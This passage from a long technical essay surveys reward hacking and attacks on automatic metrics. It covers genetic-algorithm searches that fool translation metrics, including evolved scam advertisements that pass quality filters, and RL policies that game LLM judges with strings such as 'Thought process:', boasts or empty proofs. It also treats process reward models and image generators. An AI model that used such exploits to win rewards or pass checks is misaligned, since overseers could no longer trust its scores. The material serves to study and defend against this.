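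They also counted exploits sentence by sentence, giving the algorithm the full word list and giving the reference to the metrics that use one. A result counted as adversarial if the objective score rose by more than 0.001 and UniTE fell by more than 0.001. The algorithm found adversarial translations for 142 of the 150 sentences against reference-free COMET, 113 against BLEU and 57 against reference-based COMET. The threshold is low enough to include some trivial declines, and no panel of human raters checked the counts. Still, the gap between the two versions of COMET is large, and their similar agreement with human ratings would not have predicted it.

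Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. They took good translations and swapped either the source or the reference for one belonging to another sentence. For German to English, COMET's average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Over all the language pairs, the wrong reference changed the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source. A search against such a metric has to stay close to the reference, so it has less room to produce nonsense. This dependence is also a flaw, because a correct translation can lose points for differing from the reference and a wrong one can gain points for repeating the reference's mistake.

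### What the winning translations contained

Against reference-free COMET, the algorithm added rare words, adjectives and names. It changed "Model was killed by chef" to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which raised the COMET score from 0.280 to 0.639 but lowered the UniTE score from 0.70 to −1.22. In another sentence, it replaced "the US" with "Scotland". The winning sentences almost always lost their punctuation. Jon and Bojar suspect that the metric rewards either length or specific wording regardless of the source, but the examples do not show which.

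The exploits of reference-based COMET were subtler. The algorithm changed "accusation" to "accubation" in a sentence that was otherwise almost intact. In a sentence about a bike tour of Moravia, the translation model had mistranslated the place as Moray, and the algorithm changed it to Christiania, which raised the score from 0.83 to 0.95. Amrhein and Sennrich had already selected high-scoring translations from a model's samples and found that COMET is insensitive to errors in names and numbers. The genetic algorithm found the weakness with names without being set up to look for it.

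The translations that the genetic algorithm optimised for BLEU were full of irrelevant words. One ended with "for the US. Hopedale Semitize", and its score rose from 38.9 to 54.1. The last two words probably helped by reducing the penalty for short translations, in which case any other two words would have worked as well. BLEU gives no credit for any word that is missing from the reference, so some of the strange words may have survived by chance without raising the score. To find out which changes matter, a practitioner can restore the original words one at a time and rescore the sentence after each.

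Some translation services use a reference-free metric to decide whether a translation can go out unchecked. Jon and Bojar also tried a more targeted attack, to see whether a false message could get through such a check. They had ChatGPT write 40 versions of an advertisement asking readers to send money to a bank account. These versions became the starting population, and mutations could use only words from them. For 13 of the 150 sentences, an evolved advertisement scored higher than the real translation.

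In all ten published cases, the real translation had a negative score. A filter with a sensible minimum score would have stopped those translations and most of the advertisements. But one advertisement scored 0.40, well above the 0.244 average for the model's ordinary translations.

### Several metrics in one fitness function

Adding metrics together made the search much less destructive. Jon and Bojar used the sum of BLEU and both versions of COMET as the fitness function, without giving it the human reference. The UniTE score rose to 0.395, compared with 0.369 for choosing among the original 40 candidates by the same sum. With a summed fitness function, a mutation that exploits one metric helps only if it gains more points on that metric than it loses on the other two.

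BLEU seems to have helped a lot, even though it is easy to exploit alone. Without it, the two COMET versions together gave a UniTE score of only about 0.345. BLEU compared each candidate with the model's other translations, so it probably discouraged words that none of them contained.

The held-out metrics gave conflicting results on whether the genetic algorithm did better than simple selection with the same sum. The evolved translations scored higher on UniTE but lower on a small version of COMET and on BLEURT, another neural metric, which fell from 0.726 to 0.717. Even by UniTE, 35 per cent of the evolved sentences were worse than the ones simple selection had chosen.

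In *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023) then used the algorithm to produce entries for WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They first compared the 2020 versions of COMET with their 2022 successors. Optimising an equally weighted sum of the two 2022 versions gave a UniTE score of 0.406 and a BLEURT score of 0.731. The 2020 pair gave 0.372 and 0.705, with BLEURT slightly lower than it was without optimisation.

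Jon and colleagues suggest that the newer versions cope better with invented content and unexpected words. However, weaker optimisation may explain part of the difference, because the search itself created 57 per cent of the winning translations with the newer versions, compared with 86 per cent with the older pair. Jon (2024) reports in *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* that human evaluators rated the evolved competition entries slightly higher than the unmodified ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

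To diagnose the metrics, it makes sense to attack each one separately and also to attack the sum that the real optimiser will use. The separate attacks reveal flaws that the sum may hide, and the attack on the sum shows which of those flaws an optimiser can still exploit.

### Searching for disagreement

In their 2023 study, Jon and Bojar checked the held-out score only after the search had finished. Their 2024 follow-up, GAATME, includes that score in the fitness function with a small negative weight, so the algorithm searches directly for translations that score high on the objective metric and low on the other. GAATME uses this search to produce test sets of adversarial translations for whichever metric the user chooses.

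The 2022 versions of COMET were also vulnerable. In one of Jon's examples, "Prince William, Duke of Cambridge" became "Prince Pippo, Duke of Goldwyn", and the reference-based version still gave the sentence 0.84. BLEURT gave its highest scores overwhelmingly to words that do not exist in English and had entered the word list by mistake. "By the time I got off my seat, it was gone" scored 0.397, while the winning replacement, which began "Idun epicanthi got achenium tundun", scored 0.818. Jon and Bojar had used BLEURT as a held-out metric the year before, so a held-out metric can itself have severe flaws.

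Once the held-out score is part of the search, it cannot serve as an independent check, because the optimiser now uses it. The algorithm can also score well on the new fitness function by finding a decent translation that the held-out metric wrongly marks down. Someone has to read the winning translations to find out which of the two metrics is wrong.

### Choosing the settings

The vocabulary used for mutations strongly affects the result. Jon and Bojar first tried words from the 40 starting translations, then added dictionary translations of each source word, and finally allowed any word from a large English list. The large list led to worse translations, and useful words were harder to find in it. When the reference was visible, reference-based COMET reached only 0.837 using the list, compared with 0.897 using the starting translations and dictionary. A narrow vocabulary better tests what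 a real translation system might produce, while a wide one is better for finding unsuspected flaws.

The starting population determines what the attack can show. If it consists of ordinary outputs, a successful attack shows that the optimiser can get from normal behaviour to the flaw in small steps that each survive selection. Starting with fraudulent messages tests whether the metric would accept them, even if a translation system is unlikely to write them.

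Jon and Bojar did not tune the number of generations or the other settings. In one of the two runs they plotted, the UniTE score fell overall while fitness kept rising, but in the other run both rose. Saving the best output every ten generations or so would show roughly how much optimisation is needed to exploit a flaw. The best outputs from early generations are also easier to interpret because they contain fewer irrelevant changes.

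The slowest fitness function, which combined the two versions of COMET, took five days for 150 sentences on one graphics card, or 48 minutes per sentence. A first diagnosis needs far fewer sentences. The attack succeeded least often against reference-based COMET, where it found exploits for 38 per cent of sentences. Even at that rate, an attack on ten sentences would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding no exploits, if the sentences are independent, and would take about eight hours with the slowest fitness function. Storing the scores of translations already scored should save about half of that time, because so many children are copies.

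Cost matters more when the metric is an LLM judge, meaning a language model does the scoring. At a tenth of a cent per score, the full search would cost $600 per sentence. A smaller search, with a population of 100 over 30 generations, would cost $3 but find fewer exploits.

### Attacks that damage good translations

Many attacks on metrics work in the opposite direction. They change a translation slightly and check whether the score falls too far. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, did this with 19,000 German-to-English translations and the metrics COMET, BLEURT and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the translation and the reference. They looked for small changes that kept the sentence fairly fluent but lowered the score by more than one standard deviation.

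One of their four search methods was itself a genetic algorithm, which replaced words. It succeeded on 71 to 80 per cent of translations against BERTScore and BLEURT, but on about 12 per cent against COMET. Deleting words worked better against COMET, succeeding on about 50 per cent.

A large fall in score is an error only if the translation is still nearly as good. To check this, Huang and Baldwin collected human ratings for 2,800 of the changed translations and their originals, because a program that compares meanings might share the metric's faults. In one example, "a large pot" became "a large casserole", and the human rating fell by 0.95 standard deviations while the COMET score fell by 2.44. The metrics' penalties were significantly larger than the human ones in 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and method.

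An optimiser cannot gain from a score that is too low, so these errors do not produce degenerate outputs, but they do make a search discard good candidates because of a harmless word choice. Attacks like Huang and Baldwin's find outputs that a metric underrates, whereas Jon and Bojar's search finds outputs that it overrates. A metric that passes one kind of test can therefore still fail the other.

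### What a successful attack establishes

A successful attack proves that the metric gives a high score to at least one worthless output, and that a simple search can find it. It does not show how often the flaw will appear in ordinary use. The genetic algorithm scored up to 600,000 candidates per sentence and built each generation from the highest scorers of the last. A translation service that picks the best of 40 ordinary translations will probably never have a phrase like "molluscan stalkier" among its candidates.

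Estimating the risk requires a different measurement, such as how often a metric scores an empty translation above a real one. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) tested this with real translations from an online system. For most language directions, the 2022 versions of COMET scored the empty translation higher in about 0.25 per cent of cases. The highest rate was 1.45 per cent, for reference-free COMET on German to English.

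The risk also depends on how often a system leaves a line empty. If it does so once in 10,000 lines, and the metric gives the empty line the better score in 0.25 per cent of cases, both happen together about once in 4 million lines. Training a model on the metric could raise that rate.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because it shows only that one search, with its particular vocabulary, starting population and number of generations, did not find a flaw. With BLEU as the fitness function and no human reference, the genetic algorithm changed fewer than a tenth of the translations. BLEU failed on 113 of 150 sentences once the search had access to the reference and the full word list.

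### Newer metrics

The metrics that Jon and Bojar attacked are no longer the strongest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) treats the 2022 versions of COMET as baselines for newer metrics, including MetricX-25, a 12-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to score translations, and GEMBA-v2, which uses GPT-4.1 mini as a judge. Metrics built on large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems.

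Older metrics that use a reference ranked highest for individual passages, which surprised the organisers. One of them was ChrF, whose score the genetic algorithm had raised to 87.1 with bad translations.

Some newer metrics were trained in ways that should make them harder to exploit. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) reports that the developers of XCOMET, a larger successor to COMET, added artificial examples in which they had replaced phrases or whole sentences with unrelated translations. MetricX's developers also added artificial errors. There seems to be no published genetic attack on XCOMET, MetricX-25 or GEMBA-v2, so nobody has shown how well this training protects them against one.

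Researchers have tested newer metrics on examples written for the purpose. Lavie and colleagues report that current metrics can still give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, the weakness that the investment advertisements exploited. The WMT (2026) evaluation task included a "Breaking Round", where participants submitted translations designed to make metrics fail. Such test sets require fewer resources than a search, but they contain only the kinds of error that someone thought to try.

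Entrants to the competition can also optimise more mildly, by using metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that do this, which is why the official ranking relies on human evaluation.

A closely related attack uses reinforcement learning instead of a genetic algorithm to rewrite the source text so that its translations score badly. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) used rewards based on COMET and lowered translation scores on every metric tested. One of the trained models lowered scores largely by repeating itself, and its rewritten texts contained "high high" 1,965 times.

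## What reinforcement learning finds when the metric is the reward

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so an exploit can turn up in every later output. A genetic algorithm, by contrast, produces a list of outputs that someone can read and discard. Best-of-n selection can multiply the frequency of a fault by at most n, but training has no such limit.

### How a rare error becomes a habit

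Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, where the "policy" is the model being trained. As described earlier, these methods repeatedly sample outputs, score them and reinforce the high scorers. Before reinforcing, the training program subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each output's reward to get that output's advantage. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

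Each output changes the weights by

learning rate × advantage × ∇ log p(output)

where p(output) is the probability that the policy gave to that output, and ∇ log p is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it. A worthless answer with an advantage of 2 therefore gets the same multiplier as a correct one. A flaw that the policy never samples has no effect, however generously the metric would have scored it.

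A flawed pattern that the metric rewards spreads slowly at first and then very fast. In the simplest case, a model either produces one such pattern, with a small probability p, or behaves normally, and the metric accepts the pattern more often than normal behaviour. While p is small, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the policy samples the pattern with probability p, and the other because a given change in the log-odds raises a small p by an amount roughly proportional to p. Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the one before. Someone monitoring the average output would see almost no change for most of the run and then a sudden collapse.

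### The arithmetic of GRPO

Most of the recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath. Some earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt instead, as *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, explains. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

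A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem, and a judge gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Seven are honest attempts that fail. The eighth consists only of the words "Thought process:", and the judge accepts it by mistake. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The empty answer therefore has an advantage of 0.875/0.354, or 2.47, and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.35.

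| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

If the judge accepts an empty answer and six good ones out of eight, the empty answer's advantage is a seventh of what it would be if it were the only one accepted. If the judge accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

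*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on prompts where nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed. Leaving out the division would not remove the danger, because the only accepted answer in a group of eight would still have an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.125 for each accepted answer when seven are accepted. The design is also sensible when the metric is right, since training should reinforce a rare correct solution to a hard problem.

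### Translation models trained on six metrics

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early and thorough demonstration from machine translation. It used minimum risk training, an older method that works on a similar principle. The method takes 12 candidate translations of a sentence and adjusts the model to reduce the expected loss, which is the sum over the candidates of probability times loss. Translations that the metric scores highly have a low loss, so training shifts probability towards them.

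They first trained ordinary translation models between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. Then they trained each model further with one metric at a time as the reward. They used six metrics. BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE (in two forms) appeared in the attacks described earlier. The sixth, BARTScore, scores a translation using a language model's probabilities. The table gives the changes for English-to-German translation when the reward metric was at its highest.

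| Metric used as the reward | Its own change | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | +3% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +22% | −39% | −4% |

(COMET can fall by more than 100 per cent because its scores can be negative. BLEU had little left to gain, since Yan and colleagues had already used it to choose the starting model.)

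With BLEURT as the reward, the model translated hundreds of unrelated English sentences into the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and helpful staff. It produced one version 689 times and another, which differs only in a capital letter, 386 times. Together they were its output for more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT gave the review 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.87 when it was "123". Training a German-to-English model on BARTScore produced a different universal translation, "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Two versions of different lengths appeared 141 and 137 times.

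Early in the BLEURT run, COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT. The highest BLEURT score came after 5,750 steps, compared with 550 steps for the COMET run. Yan and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best score on the reward metric, a common practice that in this case selected the collapsed model.

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many near-identical reviews ("The room was clean and comfortable"), which makes such sentences easy for a translation model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT does not penalise these sentences because its developers drew on similar corpora and added a lot of synthetic data. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, because finding the reviews in the data does not show what would have happened without them. The reviews alone also do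 not explain why only one direction failed. The same corpus contains them in English, yet training on BLEURT caused no collapse from German into English, where COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT scores.

The paper attributes BARTScore's failure to its design. A metric that scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it tends to favour text that is easy to generate, such as a repeated word. With another version of BARTScore, which measures how well the translation predicts the reference, the translation model could add a certain suffix to a correct translation without lowering the score.

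Both of their repairs gave the model a reason to keep individual words right. One mixed the metric's loss with the ordinary training loss, which measures how well the model predicts each word of the human translation:

total loss = λ × metric loss + (1 − λ) × word-prediction loss

The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. The other repair was to train on BLEURT together with BERTScore or COMET. The entropy of the output sentences, which falls when they repeat, was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 bits with either combination. An entropy of 6.58 bits corresponds to about 96 equally common sentences. The maximum for 3,003 outputs is 11.55 bits, so practically every sentence was different again.

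The entropy shows that the repetition stopped, but not that the translations were good. Yan and colleagues found flaws by looking for disagreement between metrics, and they acknowledge that this misses any flaw all the metrics share. COMET and UniTE build on the same pretrained language model, and their scores were particularly highly correlated. This weakens the genetic attack's evidence for reference-based COMET, because UniTE was the most trusted control in that experiment.

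### What LLM judges accept

When no rule can check an answer, developers often use an LLM judge, which compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used such a judge and collapsed without any prompting from the researchers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", which the judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, kept accepting.

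They then gave a range of judges ten worthless strings as answers to questions from five test sets, a method now called static probing. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of worthless outputs that a judge accepts. On one set covering many subjects, the judge from the collapsed run accepted "Thought process:" 67 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 29 per cent and Claude 4 less than 1 per cent. A specialised verifier accepted a single blank space as the answer to 67 per cent of the problems in a competition mathematics set.

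Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably. Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges on 20,000 additional worthless answers, all labelled as wrong. This brought false-positive rates close to zero for strings not in the new data.

Newer judges can still have such flaws. In an audit published in November 2026, one judge released that year accepted a lone "{" on 85 per cent of mathematics problems, but accepted almost no other string. Another judge did not accept any string on more than 1.5 per cent of the problems.

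However, static probes have trouble predicting what happens in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite weakness in rule-based checkers for mathematics, which were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer but rejected 14 per cent of correct ones, often because of unusual formatting. Adding a small language model to recheck the rejected answers raised a trained policy's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3.

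They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. On difficult cases, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But the policy trained with the improved judge learned to exploit it, and scored only 55.6 at best. The policy trained with the original model had not exploited it, even though that model also accepted many worthless strings in static probes. Huang and colleagues got better results with xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It was much harder to fool, and training against it led to no reward hacking.

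### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

Static probes measure only the judge, although a policy can exploit a flaw only if it produces the right output. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combined the false-positive rate with the policy's propensity, which is how often it produces a pattern. Multiplying the two gives the pattern's exposure. With N responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded examples is

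exposure per step = N × propensity × false-positive rate

For example, suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. Of these, 2 per cent are boasts ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct"), and the judge accepts 61 per cent of them. Another 1 per cent are empty proofs, which claim that unnamed theorems show the answer to be correct, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those. Boasts are therefore rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61), and empty proofs about 2.3 times (256 × 0.01 × 0.90). In a static probe, the empty proof would look like the bigger problem, but based on exposure we would expect the policy to exploit the boast first.

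Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 patterns that earlier researchers had described. The policy rarely produced these patterns naturally. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of them, which was far too few for a short experiment. So they seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and they rotated these proportions across three starting policies. The experiment varied how often the policy produced each pattern and left the judges' own flaws unchanged, whereas some other experiments plant a known bias in the judge.

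Before training, they measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and sampled each starting policy 4,000 times per problem set, about 5 per cent of the responses in one training run. They then did 36 main runs of 300 GRPO steps, including three controls without seeding, with the judge as the only reward. A hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. They counted a pattern as exploited if the share of outputs that showed the pattern, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

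Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the 12, it was highest on neither factor, false-positive rate or propensity.

Exposure has a smaller advantage when the task is to separate all exploited patterns from all unexploited ones. In the 24 runs with the four core judges, exposure had a 97 per cent chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, compared with 94 per cent for the false-positive rate alone. A practitioner who only wants a list of worrying patterns therefore gets most of the benefit from static probes and needs propensity mainly to predict which flaw the policy will exploit first.

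Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step took off in the main runs. The starting step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as in the simple growth model above. The fitted formula predicts that the boast takes off at about step 87 and that the empty proof, on its own, would take off at about step 119. The uncertainty ranges from about half to nearly twice the predicted step.

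These results help to explain why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' study with the original model it was tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was right on 97.9 per cent of ordinary answers, against 93.3 per cent for the original. But it accepted "{" as an answer on 63 per cent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 per cent, against 13 and 37 per cent for the original. When the same three policies were trained on hard problems with each judge, all three learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, and only one learned to exploit the original.

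### The effect of hard prompts

Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on the easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, 7 showed exploitation on the hard problems. The judges were no easier to fool on the hard problems, since they accepted 14.7 per cent of worthless patterns on both sets.

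The difference is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantage. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

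For a pattern to gain on average, the judge must accept it more often than the policy's typical response. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a score, where q is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's outputs:

propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

On hard problems, where q is 21 per cent, the boast from the example scores 0.020 and the empty proof 0.017. On easy problems, where q is 64 per cent, the boast scores slightly below zero, so training would make it rarer. The empty proof still scores 0.005, so only it could become more common. Whether a given flaw in the judge is dangerous can therefore depend on the set of prompts.

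### Patched judges and later takeovers

Blocking the flaw that a policy has exploited may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern masked, meaning that a rule always rejected it. In two of the runs they masked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as in the original runs. In the other two they masked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

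Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four masked runs, but it did not correctly predict the false-positive rate in any of them. In the remaining run, the predicted exploit was a fake system message. The judge accepted this pattern on 30 per cent of problems and the starting policy's typical output on 26 per cent, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never became more common.

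In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure ranked the two patterns differently from either the false-positive rate or propensity. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, and each exploit began within the predicted window but before its midpoint. Two of these runs seeded the boast at 2 per cent and the empty proof at 1 per cent, with the acceptance rates used above. The policy exploited the boast first in both, at steps 60 and 50.

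A later exploit sometimes replaced the first. In one of those two runs, the empty proof began to spread 20 steps after the boast and had replaced it by the end. Once the boast fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches 61 per cent, so further boasts gain almost nothing, while an empty proof, accepted 90 per cent of the time, still has a clear advantage. In the other run, the empty proof had already disappeared from the outputs, so the policy kept the boast. Six of the runs had such a replacement, and each time the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the old one. A practitioner should therefore expect the flaw with the highest exposure to be exploited first, but also repair flaws with high false-positive rates that the policy still samples.

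The main limitation is that the researchers seeded the patterns. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were worthless strings, and the three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. Even if a judge had accepted every natural instance, exposure would have started below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first. Seeding makes a causal test possible but gives little evidence of how often such patterns arise naturally. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run shows that they can arise naturally. Lyu and colleagues also cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which fine-tuning data with only 1 per cent cheating examples was enough for the cheating to return during reinforcement learning.

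The experiment also covers only one small policy and mathematics problems with integer answers. This kind of audit can measure only patterns that someone already knows about. A genetic attack on the judge could find more candidate patterns, and a practitioner could then check how often the policy produces them.

### Judges that score each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which should make it harder to get credit for a bad argument. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used two such models, Skywork and Qwen, as rewards for a small policy working on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

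The two policies exploited their reward models in different ways because the models combine step scores differently. Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its score at the last step is the reward. The policy trained on it wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Qwen checks each step for errors, and the reward is the lowest score of any step. The policy trained on it soon answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical error.

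To find out how much of Skywork's reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 per cent of the gain. The other 57 per cent survived rewording, but accuracy was so low that this part of the gain can hardly reflect correct reasoning either.

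Earlier tests would have missed both problems. Rewording ordinary solutions had changed their scores by only a few hundredths on average, so the style bias became large only on solutions that training had optimised. Qwen had also resisted an attack in which a program searched for 100 tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score, although the same attack had raised Skywork's score from 0.24 to 0.95. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning exploited Qwen faster than it exploited Skywork, because the policy could replace the whole solution instead of adding tokens to a flawed one.

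The small policy could solve almost none of these problems at the start. Genuine attempts therefore rarely earned a high reward, which made the experiment a severe test of the metrics. But the experiment is a poor guide to what a stronger policy would do, because a policy that often solves the problems would gain less from giving an empty answer.

### Stock phrases and oversaturated images

Combining several rewards does not always prevent collapse. The model in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* that ended up repeating "high" had a reward with five parts: translation difficulty, length, similarity in meaning to the original and two grammar checks. At step 2,000 its rewrites were still varied. By step 2,500 it was adding "high-five to that" to a sentence about Guinness, and by step 3,000 it had replaced the sentence with a string of high-fives.

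The weights help to explain this. A text lost 0.8 points if it didn't keep the original meaning, but could gain up to 2 points for being harder to translate. By the published scores, the string of high-fives gained about 1.5 of those 2 points. An earlier version gave more credit the closer the meaning was to the original, but this encouraged near-copies and caused an even earlier collapse. The researchers eventually chose the checkpoint from step 2,000 by watching how natural the text was and how often common word pairs appeared.

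Image generators fail in similar ways, and the results are easier to see. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained an image model using a reward that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. The model shifted from realistic images to artistic drawings, probably because the metric's highest-rated training examples were mostly artwork. When the reward depended on whether another model recognised the right number of animals, the image model learned to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles and the text "sixx ttutttas".

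In the best-documented case, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model separately on several rewards (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*). HPS, which predicts human preferences, led to vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their descriptions less well. GDino, which checks whether the requested objects are present, led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre, and measures of visual quality fell. Training on both at once gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

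Under every reward, the model also produced distorted tennis rackets, extra limbs and people merged with animals. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images made from the same description, one with such distortions and one without. HPS scored the undistorted image higher in 53 per cent of pairs, barely above chance, and a widely used aesthetic metric did so in only 42 per cent. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Neither HPS nor GDino measured these distortions, so combining them could not fix the problem.

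They then built a reward for this fault by refining the instructions to a vision-language model on about 200 example images. It picked the undistorted image 80 per cent of the time. On a separate benchmark, training on HPS alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding the new reward raised it further, to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Reward hacking had made some aspects of the pictures worse while others improved, which a single total score would not have shown.

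## Splitting the score into sub-scores

Hong and colleagues measured realism and aesthetic appeal separately. Anyone who builds a metric can do the same from the start by computing several sub-scores and combining them into a total. Logging each sub-score makes it possible to see where a rise in the total came from. Combining them well also makes a degenerate output less likely to win, because it has to do well on all of them.

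### Logging each sub-score

Suppose a search designs molecules and scores each one from 0 to 1 on predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis, then averages the three. The best candidate scores 0.7 on each at the start, and 1.0, 1.0 and 0.15 at the end. The average has risen only from 0.700 to 0.717, so someone watching it alone would think the search had stalled. In fact, the search has replaced a molecule that chemists could make with one that they almost certainly can't. This is visible in the log of sub-scores, where binding and drug-likeness each added 0.100 to the average and ease of synthesis took away 0.183.

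A lopsided gain like this is a reason to read the outputs, though some real improvements also involve a trade-off.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a log of this kind to find when exploitation began. They trained a small model on an LLM judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a planted feature, such as self-praise. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold. Exploitation began in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. Typically the total kept climbing while the first judge's score levelled off or fell.

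Training on health questions with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. Training without the bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Practitioners rarely know their judge's biases in advance, so they cannot log exactly this split, but they can record easily computed measurements of likely exploits, such as answer length, beside the reward.

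### Rules for combining sub-scores

The molecule that cannot be made scored higher under the average. The table shows how the same two molecules, and a third with a milder weakness, score under five other rules.

| Rule | Sound (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | Severe flaw (1.0, 1.0, 0.15) | Milder flaw (0.95, 0.95, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Product | 0.343 | 0.150 | 0.451 |
| Minimum | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
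| Hard gate: zero if any sub-score is below 0.4, otherwise the mean | 0.700 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Constraint: mean of the first two, with the third at least 0.6 | 0.700 | rejected | rejected |
| Pareto front | kept | kept | kept |

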